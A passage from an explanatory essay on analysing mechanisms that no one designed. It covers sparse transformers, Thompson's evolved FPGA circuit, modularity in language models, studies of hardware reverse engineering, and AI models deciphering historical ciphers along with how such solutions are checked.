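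In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest networks. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated tasks.

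The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks and, for each task, had a program remove as much of the network as possible while keeping performance above a fixed standard. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. For three tasks, the researchers also worked out by hand what the parts did, which took about a day per circuit.

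The simplest of these tasks is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and nine connections are enough to do this. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The parts involved have only 41 connections in total, so an analyst might have been able to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

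Another task is closing a list in Python, which takes one square bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. The network marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, it writes two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The network did write one bracket where two were needed, and the researchers could also make it write two instead of one by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment. This is the same kind of evidence as Alex's explanation of the bug in Jane Street's network. Ordinary networks of similar ability had the same weakness with long lists.

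A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable ordinary one, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes a network easier to interpret but less capable. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that can compete with the most capable ones.

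Sparse training seems to make individual weights meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested explanations of single weights in Gao and colleagues' coding model and in a small pair of story-writing models, one sparse and one ordinary. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed, unlike in ordinary models. This is what we would expect from Olah's argument about weights.

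To learn about an ordinary network this way, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each network's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse network's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary network. The ordinary network became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

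These were preliminary experiments on four-layer networks. To save computing power, Gao and colleagues suggest training such a sparse partner for one important kind of behaviour in a large model, such as deception. Even in their small circuits, some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other work. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case no choice of parts would make them easy to understand.

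## Analysing mechanisms that no one designed

Chip analysts rely on human design conventions, and researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism know which astronomical cycles its makers cared about. Analysts of an evolved circuit have neither kind of help, because a program produced the circuit through repeated random changes and selection. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how it did this. They could run the circuit as often as they liked, and only 32 small components contribute to its behaviour, but they never fully explained it.

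### Evolving a circuit to tell two tones apart

Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells on an FPGA, a configurable chip. Each cell computes a simple logic function and exchanges signals with its immediate neighbours, and 1,800 bits determine what the 100 cells do. The input was one of two tones, each a square wave, which jumps between a low and a high voltage. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

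The task is hard because the cells are much faster than the tones. A cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. An engineer would normally add a clock or an external timing component. Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task would be impossible.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes starting with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. A string scored higher the more this average differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 by choosing parents, favouring high scorers, often splicing two of them together, and making an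 average of 2.7 random changes to each new string. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

| Generation | Behaviour of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly copies the input to the output |
| 1,100 | Almost steady for 1 kHz, still copies 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
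| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct |

Logic gates are small groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Designers get clean zeros and ones by following rules, such as letting signals go round a feedback loop only at set moments. Thompson's program enforced no such rules, so the evolved circuit could use anything the transistors did.

### Unconnected cells that still mattered

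Thompson first removed every cell and wire that had no path to the output, which left about half of them. A program then chose cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and kept the change if the score did not fall. The program missed some cells whose individual effects were tiny but added up, so Thompson also watched the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. This left 32 cells.

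A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suspected these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An analyst with only a netlist would have had no reason to think these cells' functions mattered.

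The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded it into a different area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new area, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also worked less well on another chip of the same model. When Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the frequency at which the output switched moved up or down. The circuit worked perfectly only over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved.

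### How Thompson and Layzell analysed it

As Thompson and Layzell gradually raised the input frequency from 1 to 10 kHz, the output alternated rapidly between low and high, and was high for more and more of the time. This suggested that some of the circuit might be digital after all. They assumed for the moment that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C.

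The diagram contained feedback loops that broke the usual rules, so it could not be the whole explanation. But it was useful for predicting what happens when the input is high. An AND gate with a 0 on one input gives 0, whatever the other input is. Gates like this cut all the loops in A and B when the input is high, so both parts should settle to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which supplies the output, is a loop that feeds its own value back to itself and so can hold it.

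Thompson and Layzell then probed the working circuit and found that its output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit could classify even a single pulse. The output went high after a short pulse and low after a long one, in both cases within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. The circuit was therefore responding to how long the input had stayed high, which is 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone.

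This was surprising because, according to the diagram, nothing happens in the circuit for almost all of that time. Thompson and Layzell checked for hidden activity in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside one at a time and saw no activity in any loop, although the extra wiring sometimes stopped the circuit from working. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to observe from outside, and it found none.

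Next they simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray electrical effects, but the simulation never distinguished the tones. Neither did a copy they built from separate chips. These failures suggested that the circuit relied on a physical property of the FPGA that the logic diagram did not include.

Finally, they studied the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. The circuit's immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input it did not use.

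Thompson and Layzell saw similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit, which gave them most of the explanation. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn the differences in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output, which C then holds. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this stage in simulation. The explanation also accounted for the unconnected cells, which lay along the routes from A to the other parts, where the timing of signals was critical.

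The researchers could not explain how the length of the pulse affected part A's starting state. They ruled out hidden activity in the circuit and heating of the chip. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

Thompson and Layzell could still assess whether the circuit would keep working. Even simple systems with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and the five-second tests used during evolution would not have revealed this. But every time the input goes high, the logic returns to the same fixed state, so disturbances in the loops cannot accumulate from one cycle to the next. They therefore concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. The argument is good but incomplete, because something that records the pulse's length survives this reset, and they did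 not know what it was.

### Whether undesigned systems have separate parts

Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may have no functional decomposition (a division into parts with separate roles). Neither selection nor training requires such a division. Without one, an analyst cannot explain the system by saying what each part is for, and has to ask more specific questions about its behaviour.

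Their own circuit supports a weaker version of this claim. They found three parts with approximate roles, but the roles overlap, since C both helps decide the output and holds it.

Simulated evolution provides clearer examples. In *Facilitated Variation*, circuits of NAND gates evolved towards one unchanging goal. The goal could be divided into two XORs and an OR, but the circuits were not modular. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes an evolved circuit that checks whether x equals y and w equals z. A person could build this with 12 gates, using the four-gate XOR from the one-bit adder plus one more gate for each comparison, and two gates to combine the results. The evolved circuit uses 11, the fewest possible, but has no separate block for each comparison.

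Evolution can also produce modules under other conditions. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a simple mathematical model to help explain why modules emerge quickly when goals change over time but share the same subproblems. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* finds that penalizing connections produces modules even when the goal stays the same. Whether an undesigned system has modules therefore depends on what selection favors.

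Training a language model is a little like evolution with changing goals, because one passage may require arithmetic and the next an understanding of people's motives. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for modules in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they wrote pairs of very similar problems with different answers. They then used a fast approximation to activation patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most.

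Two tasks from the same domain, such as physical reasoning, shared an average of 12.9% of their combined top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problem and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

| Domain of the neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
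|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is better evidence of specialisation than the transistors whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong, because Han and colleagues tested each group of neurons on 45 other tasks. Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain all of the specialisation, because the older GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

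However, these modules are much less distinct than those on a chip. Neurons for different domains are mixed together in the same layers, and even related tasks have mostly different top neurons. Knowing that a group of neurons matters for physical reasoning doesn't explain how the model reasons about physics.

Some of the overlap may not come from training. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) applied the same method to Pythia-410M, a much smaller language model, from the start of training. Two of their tasks were to choose the right form of a noun after words such as "this" or "these", one with regular nouns and the other with irregular nouns. When the weights were still random, the two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline. During the first 80 or so training steps, this rose in two jumps to between 53% and 61%. Li and Li studied only two runs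 of one small model and measured overlap differently from Han and colleagues, so their result doesn't show how much of the 12.9% was there before training. It is another reason to run the same method on an untrained network.

The pattern of connections can also mislead an analyst who is looking for modules. According to *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), a network can have moderately high structural modularity while its parts have almost no separate functions.

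### What the objective and data reveal

A trained network's mechanisms have no designer whose intentions an analyst could study, but the analyst may know what the training rewarded and which data it used. In Thompson's experiment, the scoring explains why the final output is a clean high or low voltage, but not how the circuit measures a pulse, since any method that produced the right output would have scored equally well.

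Neural networks can also solve the same task in different ways. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles. Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and the shuffles swap the first two, the last two, the first two again and the last two again. Applied one at a time, they give BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB.

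Each network learned one of two algorithms, neither of which follows the shuffles one at a time. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles first. In the example, each pair of swaps moves the first object to the end, and doing that twice turns ABC into CAB. Each layer can double the number of shuffles combined, so 100 shuffles need about seven layers. The other algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. The example has four swaps, an even number, so the answer must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The network then finds the right one by a process similar to the associative algorithm.

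Li and colleagues told the algorithms apart by replacing activations and by training small classifiers to read information from each layer. In networks with the odd-or-even algorithm, a classifier could detect from fairly early layers whether the number of swaps was odd. In networks with the associative algorithm, it could do so only in the last layer or not at all. These networks also generally performed better on longer sequences. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule out algorithms but cannot prove exactly what a network does.

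Sometimes the only difference between two networks that learned different algorithms was the order of their training examples, so knowing the task and the data would not have been enough to predict which algorithm a network would use. Earlier training predicted this better. Networks that first learned only to say whether the number of swaps was odd or even went on to use the odd-or-even algorithm. Networks that started from random weights and first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents built around four topics always learned the associative algorithm. This first stage made no difference when the documents were random.

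### What saved training stages reveal

Thompson and Layzell learned a great deal from an ancestor that behaved more simply than the final circuit. Researchers can study a neural network's history in a similar way if its developers saved the weights during training. The developers of Pythia, a family of language models, published the weights from 154 points in each model's training.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through 32 of these stages in two Pythia models. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that builds one dictionary for all the stages. The same feature has a separate vector at each stage, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present.

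Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models were mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Their prediction error approached the lowest achievable with those statistics alone, so the training data explain much of what the models were doing at that stage.

Later features built on earlier ones. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which makes sense because continuing a repetition depends on information about previous tokens. Ge and colleagues also studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb has to agree with "teachers". Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing only a few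 tens of features disrupted performance on this task, which is evidence that the network was using them.

The order in which parts form can suggest which parts depend on others, but a mechanism is not always easier to understand at an early stage. Early in the modular-addition network's training, memorised answers obscured the general method.

It is also easy to misjudge when a network learns something. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) studies the readout, the last set of weights in a language model, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. At training step 1,000, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Passing the same activations through the readout from the end of training changed the preferred word to "are". Simple classifiers confirmed that the activations already contained information about whether the subject was plural,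 which the readout at step 1,000 did not yet express.

The Pythia readouts changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. This period includes step 1,000, when most of Ge and colleagues' features began to form. Someone looking only at the model's answers could mistake an improvement in the readout for the moment the network learned the grammar. He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout shortened the delay between information appearing in the activations and appearing in the answers, and left final performance almost unchanged.

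### What separately trained networks have in common

Two networks can have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights. If both develop the same mechanism, the mechanism is less likely to be an accident of one training run. If they do the task equally well with different mechanisms, the task evidently doesn't require either one.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made this comparison with about 1,200 small language models. They used 26 training configurations and trained each 50 times, or five times for the largest models. They matched every attention head in one network with the head in the same layer of another network whose attention patterns over the words of 100 prompts were most similar. They then scored the similarity of each match, where 1 means the patterns are the same.

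In one configuration with eight layers, the average similarity score was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least similar in other deep models, and longer prompts lowered the scores. An analyst who finds that particular heads in the middle of one network do a certain job should therefore not expect to find close copies of them in another. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, versions of Pythia-14M with different random starting weights learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words in much the same way over time, but the most important heads were in different layers.

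Some of this variation is avoidable. A training method that kept the weights small made the heads in deeper models considerably more alike, with almost no effect on performance. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, varied less than the heads, but they measured similarity differently there, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

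*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity between networks give higher scores to larger networks even when the similarity is spurious. Some researchers believe that capable networks are converging on one shared way of representing the world, but most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared after the paper corrected for this bias. Networks still tended to agree about which items, such as pictures or sentences, are most alike. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that it is still an open question whether representations converge overall.

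Whether two networks trained on modular addition use the same algorithm can depend on the level of description. Earlier work had distinguished "Clock" networks, which combine angles, from "Pizza" networks, which add the two positions on the circle as vectors. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both types use the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the values entering each group. In networks of both types, including two from the original study, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the values formed the flat disc expected from vector addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that both types share an algorithm, which it describes more abstractly, but notes low-level differences between them.

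That has not ended the disagreement. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, still treat the alternative computation as distinct, and report that none of their networks used it. Their main finding is that networks can spread the same algorithm over very different numbers of neurons. With a standard training method, the algorithm was spread over the equivalent of 154 of a layer's 256 neurons. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, this rose to 254.

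The networks that used more neurons held up better when Sager and colleagues deleted some at random, but those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards. Someone relying on ablation alone could easily conclude that the networks had different algorithms. For the shuffling task, by contrast, which of the two algorithms a network uses affects which sequences it gets right.

### Why a neural network is easier to test than the evolved circuit

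Thompson could copy all 1,800 bits of his circuit to another chip, but not the physical effects it relied on. A neural network does not rely on such effects, so a copy on another computer gives the same results, apart from small rounding differences. With the same hardware and settings, an analyst can repeat a run exactly.

She can also record every activation without affecting the result, whereas Thompson and Layzell's probes sometimes stopped their circuit from working. She can safely ignore a neuron with no path to the output, because it cannot influence the output through the power supply. And she can run a complete copy of the network, while their simulation left out the effect they most needed to understand.

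An unexplained result in a neural network therefore cannot be due to some unknown property of the chip.

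## How analysts spend their time and what AI agents now do

An analyst who has a complete netlist or set of weights is limited mostly by time. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, measured how people spend their time when analyzing a netlist, and an experienced software analyst has described the shortcuts he takes. AI agents can now do some of this work in hours or minutes. That could leave people with a growing number of proposed answers to check, although in some fields checking now takes little effort too.

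### Eight students and one expert

Few people have long experience of analysing netlists, and those who do rarely take part in research. Becker, Wiesen and colleagues therefore trained students for *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2020). Twenty-two volunteers studying cyber security began a 14-week course that included four practice tasks. Five dropped out and three left incomplete data. From the remaining fourteen, the researchers chose the eight who had solved the practice tasks almost perfectly, and they also recruited one professional with five years of experience.

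Each participant had to find a small structure hidden in an FPGA circuit and then change it. They had a published paper on how such structures work, but had to devise their own way of finding this one. The netlist had no errors, but also no names or module boundaries, and only 54 of its 4,653 components mattered. Of those 54, 50 were candidates for the structure, 30 of which belonged to it, and the remaining four were useful landmarks. The software recorded every component participants selected and every script they ran.

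Becker and colleagues had predicted that the work would fall into three phases, and all nine people went through them in order.

| Phase | It ends when the analyst has | Students' average share of time | Fastest student | Slowest student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying candidates | Picked out all 50 | 12% | 20 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Verifying candidates | Found the 30 real ones and read their contents | 58% | 111 minutes | 228 minutes |
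| Acting on the result | Changed all 30 | 30% | 37 minutes | 116 minutes |

All eight students solved the task, in 254 minutes on average, with a range of 169 to 398. The expert took 162 minutes, despite running more scripts than the average student (164 compared with 117) and looking at more components by hand (204 compared with 123).

Manual inspection mattered most at the start. Students made nearly half of their manual inspections in the first phase, which took up only 12% of their time. The fastest and the slowest student both came across their first relevant component this way within seven minutes.

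The slowest student wrote scripts with correct syntax 73% of the time, compared with 47% for the fastest, so programming skill does not explain the difference between them. Both got stuck on how to read data out of the candidates. The fastest student solved this in ten minutes, while the slowest needed more than seventy. The fastest had also divided the problem into smaller ones and planned for the last phase while working on the second, so he could reuse his code. Even so, the most common result of running a script was no progress for both students.

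The 58% figure is easy to over-interpret. The second phase included writing programs to extract data, so the students did not spend all of it checking their guesses. The study used only one task, and its eight students were too few for statistical tests. The comparison of strategies rests on just two students. The students also knew what kind of structure they were looking for, and their netlist had no errors, whereas one recovered from photographs usually does.

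The expert needed about as much time as the students, which Becker and colleagues took as a sign that the students were realistic substitutes for experts. It could also mean that five years of experience gave little advantage on this task, and one expert is too few to tell which explanation is right.

Later work by the same group had broadly similar results. In *The Anatomy of Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Walendy, Rummel and colleagues (2022) classified 2,445 recorded actions, again from eight trained students and one expert, and reported that two of the students took about as long as the expert. They suggest that performance depends on general mental abilities as well as expertise.

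To study more people, the group built *REVERSIM*, a browser game with small logic circuits. Players set switches so that current reaches every lamp but no danger sign. Fourteen professionals confirmed that the game resembles parts of their real work. In tests with 170 novices and intermediates, people who processed information faster tended to do better. Intermediates did better than expected on some of the harder circuits and worse on others, so more expertise did not always make people more efficient. But the game only tests how people read a small circuit, whereas the students in Bochum first had to find the right 54 components among thousands.

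### Shortcuts in software analysis

Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, described how he works to Neel Nanda in 2022. According to Nanda's notes, *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona starts by running the program on many inputs, guessing what might be going on inside, and looking for inputs on which his guesses would give different results. He then goes into the code to find the part he cares about, since decompiling a whole program is rarely the goal.

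To find that part, Yona looks for telltale patterns. For example, decompressing an image involves many multiplications of numbers with fractional parts, which are unusual elsewhere in a typical program. If the code that receives images calls a block of code, that is weak evidence that the block decompresses them. If the block also contains many of these multiplications, Yona would consider it very likely. He can then pause the program inside the block and see which other functions led to it.

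Yona says beginners tend to follow every variable from place to place, while experts make an educated guess about what a piece of code is for and examine the details only where they matter. It helps to think like the programmer, because a person would be likely to choose only a few of the many ways to write a function. Yona also decides in advance how long to spend on each idea. When the time is up, he moves to the next most promising one, even if he still has things to try, because he finds it hard to tell a dead end from a solution just out of reach.

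Yona was describing his own habits, and nobody timed him. Like him, the students in the Bochum study looked around by hand before they wrote programs. But they had to verify more, because they had to be right about all 30 components, while Yona wants just enough evidence to choose between a few guesses.

A security researcher who had worked on automated reverse engineering for three years replied that Yona's account left out the tools. Before a person looks at a program, software such as IDA or Ghidra has already analysed it, sometimes for several hours. These tools identify which instructions can follow which, track how data moves between them, and translate the result into code resembling C. An analyst can therefore start at the level of abstraction Yona recommends, but only because engineers have been improving such tools for decades. The researcher thought people studying neural networks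 had more to learn from these tools than from manual methods, because large networks need automatic analysis. Another reader objected that experts forget that they first had to learn in detail how the machine works before their guesses were any good.

The shortcuts also depend on programmers' conventions. Programs represent images and text in a few standard ways that analysts already know, but Nanda notes that finding a neural network's representations is very hard. He proposed studying small networks thoroughly, extracting their characteristic patterns, and scanning large networks for them, though he thought researchers in his field were still building intuitions. Attribution graphs now do part of what Ghidra does for programs, but a person still needs a few hours to understand each graph.

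### Old ciphers and general-purpose models

AI has very quickly changed how people decipher historical messages. A 2026 Hiru News feature describes the older method, using the example of a letter from the Thirty Years' War whose writer used up to eight different symbols for the letter E. Specialised software searched for the key, and the scholar Waldispühl used her knowledge of old German to judge the results. She described the work as going back and forth between machine and human, and thought that AI might one day do it alone.

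*‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says that by October 2026 people using general-purpose models had produced dozens of new solutions. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. He says he needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. Without digital tools, the job could have taken weeks. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that the model worked from a blurry reproduction in a 1969 journal, and that it both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which different specialists normally do.

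Sometimes the decisive step was finding the right document. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) describes five messages that Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, sent in February 1944. Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, found a message in the US Coast Guard archives that resembled one of them. He compared the two with the help of several AI models and discovered that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book. The same method then deciphered all five messages, which is much better evidence that the method is correct than one readable message would be.

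The most detailed published account concerns two lines of 32 numbers that Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, put at the end of a book in 1653. Jaff (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* that Anthropic's model solved them in 44 minutes, using 176,000 tokens and no further help. People who had tried earlier looked for a table that turned numbers into letters. The model found that the numbers come straight after 32 petitions and that Urquhart emphasizes the number 32. Each number picks out a word in the corresponding petition and stands for that word's first letter.

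The first line begins 5, 3, 27, 38. Word 5 of the first petition begins with O, word 3 of the second with G, word 27 of the third with O, and word 38 of the fourth with D. The whole line reads "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second line is a prayer for God to make him the supreme ruler of "this land".

These times are all from successful attempts, and none of the three reports gives a failure rate. Jaff had tried other models for months without a verified solution. He also told Fable to avoid the hardest ciphers and any that could have several plausible answers. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) gives similar advice on choosing problems for AI, and considers it most important that someone can clearly prove or disprove a solution. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) thinks AI is good at work that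 involves a lot of searching and testing.

### What it takes to check a decipherment

If guesses become quick to produce, checking them could become the slowest part of the work. For example, the model took six hours on Church's letter, but he then spent several evenings going over the answer and asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it.

Urquhart's lines took longer to check. Jaff had used an 1834 reprint, and readers of Schneier's blog soon pointed to a report that a 1653 copy in the British Library did not contain the cipher. Within ten days of the announcement, one reader had found a record of another 1653 copy that contained it. That reader also checked a longer Urquhart cipher, which the model had solved except for nine letters. Scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow gave the same nine unreadable letters, which ruled out a faulty digital text as the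 cause. At that point nobody had compared all 285 numbers with a physical copy. By November another codebreaker had worked through both solutions and concluded that they appeared to be correct.

Most of that effort went into establishing what Urquhart had printed. Whether a solution could be a coincidence is easier to decide, because codebreakers can calculate it. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, explains how. The danger is that a wrong key will turn the cipher text into readable language by chance. One letter from an alphabet of 26 could carry up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English is so predictable that about 75% of this is redundant, or 3.53 bits per letter. The message length at which one wrong solution is likely to exist is

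U = H / R

Here H is the number of bits needed to specify the key, and R is the redundancy per letter. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, so H is log₂ 26!, or 88.4 bits, and U is 88.4 / 3.53, or about 25 letters. To be 99.8% sure that no wrong solution fits, a codebreaker needs about 20 / R more letters, or about 31 in total. Shapiro thinks a larger margin may be wise.

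By the formula, faster guessing should do little harm when a message is long. Trying a thousand times as many keys adds about 10 bits to H, which three more letters offset. Urquhart's two lines have 64 letters and about 226 bits of redundancy, so a model could try an enormous number of rules without much risk of finding such a text by accident.

This works only if the rules are strict. In Urquhart's longer cipher, 231 of 275 readable positions fitted the proposed rule exactly, and the other 44 were off by one to three words. The model attributed these shifts to causes such as hyphens and missing words in the digital text. A solver free to move up to three words in either direction would have seven choices at every position. That freedom adds 2.8 bits per letter, which would offset most of the 3.53 bits that protect against coincidence. Because most positions needed no adjustment, the solution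 is far better supported than it would be with that much freedom, but each exception needs its own explanation.

Shapiro gives an example of what happens without strict rules. A literary scholar named Winnick noticed that three lines of Shakespeare's *Sonnets* each contain all the letters needed to write "Wriothesley" twice, and argued that Shakespeare had hidden the name of the Earl of Southampton there. But the *Sonnets* have more than 2,100 lines, and about three should have this property by chance. Winnick himself found such lines about as often in sonnets by other poets. His comparison is a control, like running an interpretability method on a network with random weights.

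Solvers have a harder time when they get no signal that they are wrong. Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters, carries four encrypted passages, three of which codebreakers solved in the 1990s. Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (2025) reported that the sculptor, Jim Sanborn, was receiving far more proposed solutions to the fourth than before, and that people who had used chatbots were completely convinced by their wrong answers. Those chatbots were much weaker than the models that solved Urquhart's ciphers, but *Verifying a solution to Kryptos K4 without ever seeing the answer*, an announcement from June 2026, still reported no success among a great many AI-assisted attempts. The organisers thought a lack of feedback might be one reason. They published ten new puzzles in the same style so that people could test whether their tools were improving.

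For some ciphers, the main obstacle seems to be, or to have been, a lack of data or human attention rather than checking. Tomokiyo told AFP that AI had solved most of his list since mid-September, and that the difficult ones left have too little relevant data. Jaff thinks the obstacle used to be human attention, because someone had to care enough to spend days on obscure books and ideas that might lead nowhere. In Urquhart's case, the clue had been in print for more than 350 years.

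### Agents that test their own explanations

Experts can also check a mathematical attack on a cipher without trusting whoever found it. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic reports that its Mythos model took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, although human experts had reviewed the design for two years. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of using the model at about $100,000. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They evidently accepted the result quickly, and nobody yet depended on the design.

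When AI agents describe a chip's netlist, equivalence proofs can replace some of the manual checking, as in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*. Other automated methods leave analysts with more manual work. *REVERSIM* cites a case study in which Klix and colleagues automated much of their analysis but still had to inspect and correct the results, even for fairly small circuits.

AI agents can also run experiments on neural networks. When two models translated the hand-written Breakout network into Python, both the analysis and the check took little effort. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested did less well, and they failed more often because of incomplete tests or faulty code than because of bad first guesses. This fits the idea that verification is the harder part. The students in Bochum similarly found their candidates quickly, then struggled to write programs to verify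 them.

The same comparison can support the opposite conclusion. If verification is slow mainly because people are slow to write the programs it needs, agents that program well should speed it up along with everything else. The slowest student in Bochum lost more than an hour to one data-extraction problem, the kind of work AI models now do routinely. Agents newer than those Khan and colleagues tested may also make fewer mistakes of this sort.

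Better programming would not settle which tests are sufficient. The Bochum students could finish because exactly 30 components belonged to the structure, and the solvers of Urquhart's cipher knew that the answer should be readable English. Analysts have no such target for an ordinary trained network. Thousands of explanations fit even a tiny XOR network, and a faster agent could list them sooner but would still need a reason to prefer one.

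## Whether a network needs to be reverse-engineered in full

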